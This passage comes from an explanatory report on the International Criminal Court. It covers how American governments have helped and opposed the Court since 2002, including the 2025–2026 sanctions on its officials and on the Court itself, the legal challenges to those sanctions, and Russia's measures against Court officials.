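**Palestine.** The Court's judges ruled in 2021 that its jurisdiction covers Gaza and the West Bank, including East Jerusalem. On 21 November 2024 they issued warrants for Netanyahu and his former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, over the war in Gaza. The charges include murder, persecution and starvation as a method of warfare. The judges also issued a warrant for Mohammed Deif, the Hamas military commander, and later ended his case because he had died.

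Israel argues that the Court has no jurisdiction because Palestine is not a state and could not give it power over Israelis. The Pre-Trial Chamber rejected this challenge as premature when it issued the warrants, but in April 2025 the Appeals Chamber ordered the Pre-Trial Chamber to consider it again. In the meantime, the chamber refused to withdraw the warrants or suspend the investigation. *Resilient Justice*, a review of the year by the advocacy group GICJ, also records these refusals.

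Israel separately argued that the Prosecutor should have sent it a new notice under Article 18 of the Rome Statute before investigating events after 7 October 2023. A majority of the Appeals Chamber rejected this argument on 15 December 2025. TRT Haber describes this as a ruling on admissibility, but Akane told the UN that it concerned notification, according to Yeni Şafak's *ICC chief says US sanctions seek to 'obstruct course of justice'*, and her account is more reliable. The warrants were still in force in November 2026 despite Israel's challenges.

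In 2020 Uyghur groups asked the Prosecutor to investigate Chinese officials for genocide and crimes against humanity. Most of the alleged crimes, including forced sterilisation, took place inside China. The groups therefore relied on the Court's reasoning about the Rohingya, and said that China had arranged for Uyghurs to be removed from Tajikistan and Cambodia, both members of the Court.

The Prosecutor's office declined the case that December. The New Republic's *Trump Threatens to Take on the ICC With Xi and Putin* gives lack of jurisdiction as the reason. The office accepted that the removals might have broken refugee and human rights law but did not think they amounted to the crime of deportation. The other alleged crimes took place entirely in China, which is not a member. By contrast, the office is investigating whether the government of Belarus, also a non-member, drove people across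 the border into Lithuania, which is a member.

The Court has issued warrants for the leaders of Russia and Israel, so it does not always avoid powerful states, but the six matters suggest that it does not treat them all alike. The legal basis for the American case was at least as good as for the others, yet only that investigation stalled because the Prosecutor chose to work on something else. Support from members may explain part of the difference. Dozens of members asked for the Ukraine investigation, and many sent money or staff, whereas no member had referred the American allegations.

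### When Washington helped

American governments have helped the Court when it pursued their adversaries or warlords whom they also wanted to stop. In March 2005 the Security Council voted to refer Darfur, where Sudan's government and allied militias were killing civilians, to the Court. The George W. Bush administration opposed the Court and had proposed a separate African tribunal, but it abstained rather than veto the referral. The resolution protected Americans by exempting personnel from non-member states other than Sudan from the Court's jurisdiction when they took part in authorised operations there.

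The referral led to a conviction twenty years later, in October 2025, when the Court found Ali Muhammad Ali Abd-Al-Rahman, a leader of the Janjaweed militia, guilty of war crimes and crimes against humanity in Darfur. He is a citizen of Sudan, which has never joined, so the Court has convicted a non-member's national. But it did so under a Security Council referral, which the United States had accepted in Rome as a basis for jurisdiction over non-members.

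The Obama administration went further over Libya, voting on 26 February 2011 for Resolution 1970, which referred the situation there to the Court and contained a similar exemption. China and Russia also voted for it. The Court has yet to convict anyone from Libya, but arrests continue. German police detained Khaled El Hishri, a former prison official, in July 2025, and the Court had him in custody by 1 December, according to Parliamentarians for Global Action, a network of legislators.

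American officials also helped to bring in two rebels. Ntaganda walked into the US embassy in Rwanda in 2013 and asked to go to The Hague, and the embassy arranged his transfer. In January 2015 American forces in central Africa took custody of Dominic Ongwen, a commander in the Ugandan rebel group the Lord's Resistance Army, before his transfer to the Court. The judges later convicted both men.

Helping the Court on Ukraine caused more argument in Washington, because Russia, like the United States, was not a member. Congress relaxed its restrictions on assistance to the Court at the end of 2022. The Defense Department still opposed sharing evidence of Russian crimes, fearing a precedent that others could use against American soldiers. In July 2023, President Joe Biden ordered the government to share the evidence.

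### Can such a court work without American power?

Jack Goldsmith, an American law professor who later led the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, predicted that the Court would fail in a 2003 article, *The Self-Defeating International Criminal Court*. He argued that the Court would need American political, military and economic support because it could not arrest anyone itself, but that it had made this support impossible by claiming jurisdiction over Americans. He thought the Court might also do harm, because a United States that feared prosecution would be less willing to send troops to protect people from atrocities. He and the political scientist Stephen Krasner called the belief that the Court might save lives "wishful thinking" in another article that year, which Jo and Simmons quote.

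Goldsmith was right that power is important. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia gained custody of Slobodan Milošević, Serbia's former president, in 2001 after the United States threatened to withhold aid. The ICC has no comparable leverage over Russia or Israel, and its 34 suspects still at large show how much it depends on governments that may not want to help.

Goldsmith's prediction about American behaviour was less accurate. The United States did not become a consistent opponent, and it gave the Court useful help while rejecting its jurisdiction over Americans. There is little evidence that fear of the Court kept American troops at home. Washington threatened to end UN peacekeeping in Bosnia because of the Court in 2002, which supports Goldsmith, but it kept forces in Afghanistan for eighteen years after that country joined the Court. It also took part in the 2011 bombing of Libya,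 although the exemption in the referral makes Libya a poor test.

The Court has also gained custody of important suspects without help from the United States. Philippine police arrested Duterte and German police arrested El Hishri. Each arrest required only that the government with control of the suspect was willing to cooperate. American pressure can sometimes create that willingness, but so can a change of government or a member's respect for its treaty obligations.

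In *The International Criminal Court and Organised Violence*, Cacciatori and Kivimäki (2026) examined all 15 operations that they count as the Court's. Deaths from organised violence fell after the Court's investigations, but fell less where great powers had committed military resources. They conclude that the Court does better through cooperation and dialogue than through force. The comparison does not show that American help is harmful, because great powers may have sent forces to the conflicts that were hardest to stop. But it does count against Goldsmith's claim that the Court could achieve nothing without that help.

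His argument would be stronger if he had stressed the damage that American hostility could do. The Court managed without full American support for most of its existence, but it used banks, software and other services that depend on access to the United States. Sanctions on the whole Court could cut off that access, which could stop its work even where governments want to cooperate.

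## How did the United States fight the Court from 2001 to 2009, and did it work?

Under George W. Bush, the United States tried to keep Americans from ever standing trial in The Hague. It renounced its signature of the Rome Statute, cut aid to member states, used its veto in the Security Council and persuaded about 100 governments to promise not to hand Americans over. No government surrendered an American to the Court in these years, but the campaign probably had little to do with that. The Court's membership kept growing, and by 2009 the United States had dropped the aid cuts because they were hurting US interests.

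### The renounced signature

On 6 May 2002, the administration removed a legal obstacle to the rest of its campaign by writing to the UN that the United States would not join the Court. Until then, the United States had a signatory's duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose, and it could have breached that duty by pressing other governments not to surrender suspects to the Court. The letter did not affect the Court's jurisdiction over Americans, which had never depended on the US signature.

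### The American Service-Members' Protection Act

Bush signed this law on 2 August 2002, a month after the Rome Statute entered into force. Congress justified it partly by quoting the previous administration. The Act's findings, in the U.S. Code, include David Scheffer's complaint about the Court's power over American troops.

The Act bars federal, state and local authorities from helping the Court with arrests, searches or evidence, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2006 report to Congress, *U.S. Policy Regarding the International Criminal Court (ICC)*. It also bars the Court's investigators from working on American soil, and restricts American participation in UN peacekeeping unless the troops are protected from the Court or the president certifies that the mission is in the national interest.

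The United States affected other countries most by banning military aid to the Court's members from 1 July 2003. The ban covered both grants for buying American weapons and training for foreign officers. NATO members and "major non-NATO allies" such as Japan, Australia and Argentina were exempt. Other Court members could keep their aid by signing an immunity agreement, and the president could waive the ban for a country if he thought this important to the national interest. According to Statewatch (2012), a civil liberties group, 35 countries lost military aid that July, including some in the Baltic region and eastern Europe.

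The most notorious section authorises the president to use "all means necessary and appropriate" to free Americans and certain allied citizens held by the Court. Critics called the law the "Hague Invasion Act". The section rules out bribes but does not otherwise say which means are appropriate. An American raid on the Netherlands, a NATO ally, was never likely, so the section worked mainly as a warning.

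The Act still allows the United States to help bring foreigners accused of atrocities to justice, and names Saddam Hussein and Osama bin Laden as examples. It also let the president lift the restrictions on military aid and peacekeeping everywhere if the Court agreed not to claim jurisdiction over Americans for their official acts, but the Court never agreed.

### Pressure through the Security Council

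The United States used its Security Council veto against a peacekeeping mission because it could not use it to stop a case at the Court. In June 2002 it threatened to block the renewal of the UN mission in Bosnia unless the Council gave American personnel full immunity from the Court, and on 30 June it vetoed the renewal. The Council kept the mission going with short extensions while it negotiated.

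In July the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1422, asking the Court to refrain for twelve months from investigating or prosecuting personnel from states that had not joined it over their part in UN missions or UN-authorised operations. In June 2003 the Council renewed the request for another year in Resolution 1487.

Many of the Court's member states thought this abused Article 16, which lets the Council suspend cases. They argued that the article was meant for particular cases in which a prosecution might interfere with the Council's work, not for a general exemption before any case existed. The United States got much less than it had asked for, because the exemption was temporary and did not cover American operations outside a UN mandate.

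The Bush administration wanted to renew the exemption again in 2004, but photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq had appeared that spring. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan urged the Council not to renew it. The administration gave up when it could not find enough votes, and the exemption lapsed at the end of June.

### The immunity agreements

The administration put most of its effort into bilateral immunity agreements. Each state that signed one promised not to surrender Americans to the Court without American consent. The promise covered current and former soldiers and officials, and usually every other American citizen. Some agreements also bound the United States not to surrender the other state's people. Ruth Wedgwood, an international lawyer who shared many of the administration's concerns about the Court, described a standard text on the State Department's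 website with only the country's name left to fill in.

On 2 May 2005 Angola became the 100th country to sign an Article 98 agreement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Article 98 Agreements and Sanctions on U.S. Foreign Aid to Latin America* (2007). That total overstates the campaign's success. Some governments signed but never got parliamentary approval. Others did not belong to the Court and so had no duty to surrender anyone to it, though an agreement could still be useful if they joined later. In Latin America and the Caribbean, 15 countries had signed by March 2007, but only nine of the Court's 22 members in the region had an agreement in force.

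In December 2004, Congress passed the Nethercutt Amendment, which extended the sanctions from military aid to the Economic Support Fund. The fund paid for programmes such as court reform and anti-corruption work. Charities in a sanctioned country could still receive this money, but its government could not.

### Does Article 98 permit these agreements?

The administration relied on the second paragraph of Article 98, which protects agreements under which a state needs "the consent of a sending State" to surrender someone. Scoop's *U.S. So-Called "Article 98" Agreements*, a Q&A from September 2002, reports that many lawyers, governments and NGOs thought the United States was misusing the article.

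Critics argued first that the agreements covered too many people. The article uses the term "sending State", which comes from status-of-forces agreements and means a state that posts its troops or officials in another country. The United States does not send American tourists or arms dealers abroad in this sense. The administration could answer that the article refers to "a person of that State", which could mean any citizen. The critics had the stronger argument, because on the American reading the word "sending" would add nothing.

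They also argued that the article protects only agreements that already existed when a state joined the Court, so a member that later promises not to surrender Americans breaks its duty to cooperate. The United States had the stronger case here, because the text sets no such limit and governments regularly need new status-of-forces agreements when they send troops to new places.

Critics also complained that an American suspect might escape trial altogether. The standard agreement noted that the United States intended to prosecute crimes where appropriate, but did not oblige it to do so.

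The European Union took a middle position. In guidelines that its foreign ministers adopted on 30 September 2002, it said that a member of the Court could not sign the American text without breaking its obligations. But it allowed a narrower agreement that covered only people whom the United States had sent abroad, did not protect citizens of the Court's members, and ensured that suspects did not go unpunished. Existing status-of-forces agreements would remain valid.

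Human rights groups thought the EU had conceded too much. But Washington wanted protection for all Americans, and no EU member signed an agreement. The EU also warned countries hoping to join against signing. Romania had already signed one in August 2002, before the guidelines existed, but never ratified it.

Wedgwood told a Senate subcommittee in 2006 that the EU would object to new status-of-forces agreements as much as it did to the immunity agreements. The EU's guidelines suggest otherwise, since they allowed an exemption for people on official business. The Court has never ruled on the immunity agreements because it has not publicly asked any state to surrender an American.

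### Who signed and who refused

The American demand gave researchers an unusual chance to see whether treaties change what governments do. Most states keep most of their treaties, but perhaps only because they join the ones they already meant to follow. Here, a powerful state penalized governments for keeping a commitment they had already made.

Kelley (2007), in *Who Keeps International Commitments and Why?*, compared the states that signed with those that refused, including states outside the Court. American power and the threat of sanctions explained some of the signatures. But many of the governments that refused spoke of the Court's moral value, and those with a strong rule of law at home stressed that they should keep their word. Kelley concludes that joining a treaty constrains governments, and that some refused out of principle.

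But a government's public statements are weak evidence of its motives. Many countries with a strong rule of law were also NATO members or other close allies, so they were exempt from the aid cuts and lost little by refusing.

Nooruddin and Payton (2010), in *Dynamics of Influence in International Politics*, put more weight on power. They found that a country's relative power and its dependence on others helped explain whether it signed, while alliances and security ties seemed to matter less than earlier research had assumed. The two studies are compatible, since a government can value the Court and still sign because it needs American support.

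Regional differences fit the argument about dependence, though they do not prove it. Cotton reports in the *African Human Rights Law Journal* that 37 of 47 countries in sub-Saharan Africa had signed by May 2007. That is almost four in five, compared with about half in Latin America and the Caribbean. Cotton also reports that 54 governments worldwide had publicly refused.

The best evidence for Kelley's view comes from countries that did lose aid. Mexico joined the Court in October 2005 knowing this would expose it to sanctions. A government spokesman said it would support the Court "whatever the cost". In the 2004 financial year Mexico had received $11.4 million from the Economic Support Fund, one of the programmes now at risk.

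Ecuador also refused, and lost about $1.2 million in economic aid and $1.3 million in military aid, according to the chairman's opening statement in *The Impact on Latin America of the American Servicemembers' Protection Act* (2007), the record of a March 2006 hearing of the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations. Barbados's ambassador to the Organization of American States said, "We will not change our principles for any amount of money," but Barbados stood to lose only about $300,000 for military training.

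Bolivia's government signed an agreement, but its congress did not ratify it. The Bush administration's budget for 2007 would have cut American military aid to Bolivia by 96 per cent.

Governments had political reasons to refuse as well as principled ones. Adam Isacson, who monitored American military aid at the Center for International Policy, a Washington research group, told the senators that elected leaders were treating their refusals as a badge of honour. Standing up to Washington was popular, especially after Abu Ghraib, and governments lost little by it. American aid for fighting drugs and terrorism continued, and officers from all the sanctioned countries still attended an American military school in Georgia.

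### Why Washington gave up the aid cuts

The first influential complaints came from the American military. In 2005 General Bantz Craddock, who commanded US forces in Latin America, told Congress that the Act had the "unintended consequence" of cutting his access to partner countries. Eleven of the 22 countries then under sanctions were in his region, and Mexico soon became the twelfth. He warned that other powers were filling the gap. Witnesses at the 2006 hearing said Latin American officers might train in China, Russia, Cuba or Venezuela instead.

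In the 2003 financial year, the United States spent only $4.65 million on training 771 officers and civilian officials from the 12 Latin American countries that later came under sanctions. The following year, of the 12, only Bolivia, which had a temporary waiver, took part. American commanders valued the programme because it introduced them to people who might later run their countries' armed forces.

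The cuts also hit the wrong people, because civilian politicians decided whether to sign an immunity agreement but their armed forces lost the training. After the Nethercutt Amendment, the United States could no longer pay the governments of Bolivia, Peru and Ecuador to carry out reforms that it wanted. Isacson calculated that Economic Support Fund aid to the sanctioned Latin American countries would fall from $52 million in 2003 to $23 million in 2006.

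The administration was divided over the cuts in military aid. The Defense Department opposed them, while the State Department office responsible for military affairs reportedly wanted to keep the cuts. Neither department sent a witness to the March 2006 hearing. That month Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice conceded that sanctioning important military partners was "sort of the same as shooting ourselves in the foot".

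The retreat took about three years:

- In October 2006 Bush waived the ban on military training for 21 countries, and two weeks later signed a law that ended it altogether.
- In November 2006 he waived the limits on economic aid for 14 countries, including Mexico, Ecuador, Kenya and South Africa.
- In January 2008 Congress repealed what was left of the military aid ban.
- In March 2009, under Barack Obama, Congress dropped the Nethercutt Amendment from the annual spending law.

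Bush's administration had also become less hostile to the Court, and in 2005 it let the Security Council refer Darfur to the Court. Obama's officials went further. They sent observers to the members' meetings and, at the Kampala conference, promised practical help with the Court's existing cases, as the Congressional Research Service reports. But Obama did not cancel the immunity agreements, and the rest of the Act stayed in force, including the authority to free prisoners.

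### What the campaign achieved

The United States mainly wanted to protect Americans from prosecution, and the Court did not charge any American in these years. Its first prosecutor, Luis Moreno Ocampo, concentrated on African wars. In February 2006 he declined to investigate allegations about the war in Iraq, which the Congressional Research Service took as a sign of reluctance to investigate the United States. However, the Court had no jurisdiction over Americans in Iraq, because neither country was a member. American hostility may have made the Prosecutor more cautious elsewhere, but there is no direct evidence of this.

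The immunity agreements also protected Americans less than their number suggests, because they restricted only the surrender of Americans to the Court. Afghanistan signed one in 2002, but the Court later authorised an investigation there anyway. An accused American would have had to avoid Canada, Mexico, Brazil and most of Europe, where no such agreement applied, though he would have been safer in the countries that had signed.

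The campaign did not stop the Court from gaining members. The administration had said it did not intend to undermine the Court, but its aid cuts applied only to members, which discouraged governments from joining. Membership still rose from 66 states in April 2002 to 104 in March 2007. Barbour and Weed (2010), in *The International Criminal Court (ICC)*, count 110 in March 2010.

Some countries might have joined sooner without the threat of sanctions. Witnesses at the 2006 hearing expected Chile to ratify within months, but it ratified only in June 2009, after Congress had lifted the sanctions. Chile also had to amend its constitution first, so the sanctions may not explain the delay.

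The United States lost mainly influence and goodwill in the campaign, and those losses are hard to measure. Peter DeShazo, a former State Department official, had warned the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations that the sanctions could make it harder to keep using the Manta air base in Ecuador, from which American planes tracked drug flights. The Americans left Manta in 2009. While running for president, Rafael Correa had promised to close the base, so the sanctions were at most one of several causes.

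The way the campaign ended also weakened future threats of this kind. Wedgwood had warned that governments that had already signed would feel abandoned if Washington made exceptions. When Congress ended the sanctions, countries that had refused to sign became eligible for the aid again without having to promise anything.

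## What have the United States and Russia done to the Court since 2020?

The United States first put financial sanctions on the Court's officials, then on outsiders who had helped them, and, on 9 October 2026, on the Court itself. A temporary licence lets most of the Court's business continue until 7 April 2027. The Trump administration wants the member states to use that time to meet its demands. Russia has convicted Court officials in their absence and, according to Dutch intelligence, tried to place a spy at the Court. The American measures are the greater threat, because the Court needs banks and software companies that depend on access to the United States.

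### How the sanctions work

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president restrict dealings in foreigners' property once he declares a national emergency over a threat from abroad. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) publishes a list of the people and organisations affected.

A listing freezes everything the person owns that is in the United States or held by an American company. He still owns these assets but cannot use them. "US persons" may not give him funds, goods or services, or accept any from him. The term covers American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organised under American law, including their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States. An American who wilfully breaks the ban risks up to 20 years in prison.

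A Dutch bank is not a US person, so the ban does not directly prevent it from keeping a judge's account in euros. But the judge's dollar payments would normally pass through an American bank, which must stop them. The United States can also penalise a foreign company that causes an American one to break the rules, and it can list anyone who provides services to a listed person. Losing access to dollars would cost a bank far more than it could earn from one judge, so it has good reason to close the account even if no law requires it to.

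### From two officials to the whole Court

President Trump signed the first sanctions order, Executive Order 13928, in June 2020, three months after the Court's appeal judges authorised the Afghanistan investigation. That September his administration sanctioned the Prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, and one of her senior staff. President Biden revoked the order on 1 April 2021, though his administration still rejected the Court's jurisdiction over Americans and Israelis.

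Trump signed a new executive order, No. 14203, on 6 February 2025, less than three weeks after returning to office. According to *Understanding U.S. Sanctions Against The International Criminal Court* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Steptoe, the order allows the administration to list for sanctions any foreigner who has "directly engaged" in the Court's efforts to investigate, arrest or prosecute a "protected person" without the consent of that person's country. The administration may also list anyone who has materially supported such efforts or a listed person, or who has acted on a listed person's behalf.

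Protected persons are Americans and the citizens or lawful residents of allied countries that have not accepted the Court's jurisdiction. Allied countries are NATO members and "major non-NATO allies", which include Israel. Russians are not protected, so the case against Putin is not in itself a reason to list anyone. Helping with that case can still be risky if the help goes to a listed person.

The table combines the Treasury's and State Department's announcements.

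| Date | Added to the list | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Karim Khan, then the Prosecutor | 1 |
| 5 June 2025 | Four judges | 5 |
| 9 July 2025 | Francesca Albanese, the UN special rapporteur on the Palestinian territories | 6 |
| 20 August 2025 | Two judges and both deputy prosecutors | 10 |
| 4 September 2025 | Three Palestinian human rights groups | 13 |
| 18 December 2025 | Two judges | 15 |
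| 18 August 2026 | The Court's president, Tomoko Akane, and a senior trial lawyer, Abdoulaye Seye | 17 |
| 9 October 2026 | The Court | 18 |

News reports give different totals because they count different things. The State Department's October announcement, which Tulsa Today's *International Criminal Court Sanctions* (2026) reproduces, puts the number sanctioned before that day at 17 "persons", a legal term that includes organisations. Steptoe mistakenly calls them 17 individuals. They were 13 Court officials (nine judges and four people from the Prosecutor's office), Albanese and the three Palestinian groups. Reports from early December 2025 that mention nine officials were also right, because the administration listed two more judges only later that month.

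Some of the sanctions punished particular judicial decisions. Rubio (2025) said in *Sanctioning ICC Judges Directly Engaged in the Illegitimate Targeting of Israel* that the two judges he sanctioned on 18 December had voted with the majority against Israel's appeal three days earlier. Seye was on the team that had sought the warrant for Netanyahu and was a candidate for election as a judge.

The administration's stated aim changed in July 2026. Rubio announced a campaign to "dismantle" the Court, and the State Department promised to "systematically disable the ICC's ability to operate", according to the copy of its announcement in Human Rights Voices' *State Department Launches Campaign to Dismantle International Criminal Court’s Threat* (2026). The measures it was considering included calls on members to withdraw and pressure on countries that work with American police and armed forces or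 rely on American protection, according to Zoryan Institute's *Rubio's threat to dismantle the International Criminal Court is doomed to fail*. The Jerusalem Post's *US moves against ICC, calls for NATO allies to withdraw* reports that three NATO diplomats told reporters Washington had asked alliance members to leave the treaty.

### The court-wide sanctions and the licences

On 9 October the State Department listed the Court under the same clause of the 2025 order that it had used for individuals. The listing does not automatically sanction the Court's employees. The same day, OFAC issued four general licences, which are standing permissions for dealings that the sanctions would otherwise prohibit.

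| Licence | What it allows |
|---|---|
| 13 | Transactions needed to maintain or wind down the Court's operations and contracts, including members' contributions, salaries, health insurance, rent and routine services, until 12:01 a.m. Washington time on 7 April 2027 |
| 14 | Certain telecommunications, internet communications and business software |
| 15 | Certain pension payments |
| 16 | Certain transactions needed to keep nine named people in detention |

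The sanctions have legally applied since 9 October, but Licence 13 temporarily permits most of what they forbid. News reports often say that the sanctions will take effect in April. The difference matters because the administration can change the licence early. The State Department said it could adjust the licence "in response to the success or failure" of efforts to address its concerns. Steptoe warns members not to assume that OFAC will renew it.

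If Licence 13 expires, American companies could still supply some software and communications under Licence 14, but a supplier may decide the remaining business is not worth the legal risk. None of the four licences covers dealings with officials the administration has listed individually. An American bank may therefore handle the Court's payroll for now, but needs separate permission to handle Akane's salary.

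The Court received much more time than its officials did. When OFAC listed Akane and Seye, it gave companies only a month, until 17 September, to end their dealings with them. The Court's longer deadline is consistent with Rubio's statement that he wanted to give the members a chance to negotiate. It also gives suppliers six months to stop working with the Court.

### What Washington wants

The Trump administration has changed its demands and has not published a full list of them. In December 2025 an unnamed official said there was growing concern that the Court would pursue Trump, the vice-president and the secretary of war in 2029, after their terms end. "That is unacceptable, and we will not allow it to happen," the official said (The National, 2025). The administration wanted the Court's member states to amend the Rome Statute to rule this out.

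By August 2026 the United States was asking for more than its 2025 order, which protects only Americans and allies. In a State Department statement quoted in Townhall's *Secretary of State Marco Rubio Just Escalated America's War* (2026), Rubio said that the Court's "ability to target American nationals and those of other non-States Parties must end". This would protect the citizens of every non-member, including Russians.

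In October Rubio was less specific and did not say which changes would be enough. "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ICC," he said, according to The Jewish Press' *US Sanctions Entire International Criminal Court in The Hague* (2026). At the end of November, Reuters reported that Washington wanted the Court's powers to apply only to members' nationals, in an article that Arab News carried as *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions*. Dominican Republic Post's *Trump wants the ICC to change Rome Statute rules* (2026), a reprint from Al Jazeera, adds that Washington wants the exemption to cover current and former heads of state, and wants the Court to drop its Palestine investigation.

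The administration's main reason is still that the United States never agreed to the Court's authority. Rubio said that Republicans and Democrats had both rejected the prosecution of Americans for decades, which is broadly true. He also argued that American troops should not face prosecution by the Court when many of its members rely on those troops for their defence. The Afghanistan investigation is still formally open, so the administration's objection is not purely hypothetical.

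Rubio has added newer worries, saying that the Court threatened Americans who carry out Trump's immigration policies or attack boats suspected of carrying drugs, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions International Criminal Court president, senior lawyer*. The worry about boats has some basis in the Rome Statute, because the Court's jurisdiction extends to crimes aboard a ship registered in a member state. Prosecutors would still have to prove that a strike met the definition of a war crime or a crime against humanity.

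Trump has said that the campaign is meant to defend Netanyahu and others, not himself. That is hard to reconcile with the official's remarks about 2029, although the administration could easily have both aims.

The American demands go well beyond the strongest part of the American legal case. The argument for exempting serving heads of state is serious, but customary law does not give former leaders the same protection. Limiting the Court's jurisdiction to members' nationals would also end its power over Russian soldiers in Ukraine and over the Myanmar officers who drove the Rohingya into Bangladesh.

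Some American critics of the Court also oppose the campaign against it. One is John Bellinger, who was the State Department's legal adviser from 2005 to 2009, when the Bush administration was softening its policy toward the Court. In *The ICC Has Real Flaws*, he calls the Court seriously and perhaps irreparably flawed but argues against dismantling it without an alternative.

The members could not amend the treaty by the April deadline even if they agreed to. *ICC under US sanctions*, by Infokava, cites JusticeInfo's estimate that they could vote on an amendment in December 2027 at the earliest. Members would then have to ratify it. The State Department has asked only for "meaningful progress" by April, which leaves it free to decide what counts as progress.

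### What the sanctions have done so far

The listed officials have felt the effects most directly. Truthout's *Admin Reportedly Pushing ICC to Exempt Trump From War Crimes Prosecution* reports that Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, said she had lost access to all her credit cards and bank accounts. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge, told Le Monde in November 2025 that American companies had closed his accounts and that Expedia had cancelled his booking at a hotel in France. The Online Citizen's *US judge blocks Trump sanctions on UN Palestine expert Francesca Albanese* (2026) reports that Albanese had no bank account, could not enter the United States and lost her links with major American universities.

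The Court's most urgent problem as an institution is banking. It needs an account to pay about 900 staff and receive money from 125 governments. Infokava, citing JusticeInfo, says the Court paid its staff part of their 2026 salaries in advance and ended a contract with a French insurer. These steps were partly precautions. While the licences are in force, it is an overstatement to say, as Infokava does, that the sanctions have cut the Court off from American banks and technology companies.

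In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Khan, whom the United States had sanctioned, had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Many people concluded that Microsoft had cut off the whole Court, but the evidence shows only that Khan lost his account. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had never stopped or suspended its services to the Court. Microsoft acknowledged that Khan's access had ended after talks with the Court, but did not say which of them made the decision.

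The Court has since decided not to depend on Microsoft. According to a Reuters report cited by Steptoe, the Court had spent months moving its office computers to open-source software before the court-wide sanctions. Computers running open-source software may still need American hardware, security services or internet providers.

The sanctions have also disrupted help for victims. The Trust Fund for Victims, which the members set up alongside the Court, runs medical and other programmes for people harmed by crimes the Court deals with. Its director, Deborah Ruiz Verduzco, said that one medical care project had fallen more than a year behind because a partner organisation withdrew over the sanctions. She did not say that OFAC had ordered the partner to leave.

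The sanctions also make it harder to collect evidence. Matthew Smith, an American who runs the human rights group Fortify Rights, had given the Prosecutor's office evidence about crimes against the Rohingya. In a 2025 lawsuit, he said he had stopped for fear of penalties. His work had nothing to do with Americans or Israelis, but the order prohibits services to a listed prosecutor regardless of which case they concern. According to The Intercept, YouTube deleted the channels of the three listed Palestinian groups, removing more than 700 videos. Some documented alleged Israeli abuses. Copies may exist elsewhere.

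It is harder to tell whether the sanctions have changed the Court's decisions. Since the new order, its judges have kept the Israeli warrants in force and opened Duterte's trial. But outsiders cannot know which investigations prosecutors decided not to pursue or which witnesses stayed away.

### The lawsuits in American courts

Americans have had some success challenging the sanctions in court, because the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects their freedom of speech. In January 2021 a federal judge in New York blocked the government from using the 2020 order against four law professors and the Open Society Justice Initiative, a legal organisation that had worked with the Court. In July 2025 a judge in Maine gave Smith and another American advocate similar protection from the new order, which the judge thought restricted more speech than necessary. These rulings protected the plaintiffs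 but did not take anybody off the sanctions list.

Albanese's case tested whether a foreigner could use the same argument. The UN would not let her sue, so her husband and their daughter, an American citizen, sued on her behalf. On 13 May 2026 Judge Richard Leon ordered the government to stop enforcing the listing. He found that Albanese had constitutional rights because of her strong connections with the United States, where she owned a flat and had lived and given birth to her daughter.

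OFAC restored Albanese to the list two weeks later, after the government appealed (Woldemariam, 2026, *Judge Leon's Preliminary Injunction to Remove Albanese from Sanctions List*). On 15 June the federal appeals court in Washington suspended most of Leon's order until it decides the appeal. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by one of his two colleagues, explained why in *Cali v. Trump* (D.C. Circuit, 2026). The government had said it was punishing statements Albanese made abroad, including a legal brief she filed with the Court in support of the Israeli warrants. Katsas wrote that the First Amendment does not protect what foreigners say abroad, even if they own property in the United States.

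He also gave weight to the government's aim of deterring the prosecution of an ally's leaders for official acts in a war. He thought the family would suffer little during the appeal, because they live in Tunisia and OFAC had licensed the payments Albanese needs to make as a parent. The appeals court required the government to respect those licences. Katsas suggested Albanese might have been able to challenge the freeze on her flat under the Fifth Amendment, which protects property, but her family had relied on free speech.

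His reasoning makes it harder for the Court's judges to rely on the First Amendment, because most of them are foreigners working in The Hague. Three of them sued the administration in June 2026, arguing that the sanctions were unlawful. A claim that Trump had exceeded the powers Congress gave him would not depend on the First Amendment, but American courts usually defer to presidents on foreign policy emergencies.

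American organisations are better placed to challenge the sanctions. On 11 August the American Friends Service Committee, the Center for Constitutional Rights, the Open Society Institute and Human Rights Watch filed a joint suit (Human Rights Watch, *US Sanctions 2 More International Criminal Court Officials*, 2026). They want a federal court to strike down the sanctions programme that the Court-wide measures also depend on. If they win protection only for their own work, as earlier plaintiffs did, the Court will still have trouble with its banks.

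### Russia's measures

Within days of the Court's March 2023 warrant for Putin, Russia's Investigative Committee, which handles serious crimes, opened a case against Khan and three judges, including Akane. It accused them of pursuing a man they knew to be innocent. The Interior Ministry later put them and other Court officials on its wanted list. In April 2023 Putin signed a law that made it a crime to help carry out the decisions of international bodies to which Russia does not belong.

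In December 2025 a Moscow court convicted Khan and several judges in their absence and sentenced Khan to 15 years in prison. The officials have to avoid Russia and any country that might hand them over. But Russia cannot easily close their bank accounts in Europe, so the verdicts affect their daily lives less than the American sanctions do. Russia is the only country besides the United States to have sanctioned Akane (Shelton 2026, *US imposes new sanctions on ICC president, senior lawyer*).

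The best-documented case of espionage began before the warrant. In June 2022 the Dutch intelligence service announced that it had stopped a Russian military intelligence officer from starting an internship at the Court. It identified him as Sergey Cherkasov, who had travelled as a Brazilian named Viktor Muller Ferreira. As an intern, he could have met staff and perhaps gained access to the Court's computer systems while the Court was investigating crimes in Georgia and Ukraine. The Dutch sent him back to Brazil, where a court convicted him of using false documents. American prosecutors later charged him as a Russian agent. Russia sought his extradition, saying he was wanted for drug trafficking.

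Responsibility for the cyberattacks is much less clear. Hackers broke into the Court's systems in September 2023, and the Court said the attack was sophisticated and aimed at espionage. It reported another sophisticated attack in June 2025 but did not publicly blame any government for either one. Russia had a motive and has skilled hackers, but other governments also had reasons to spy on the Court. In 2024 the Guardian and two Israeli publications reported that Israeli intelligence had monitored the Court's officials for years, which Israel denied.

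### The Shenzhen declaration

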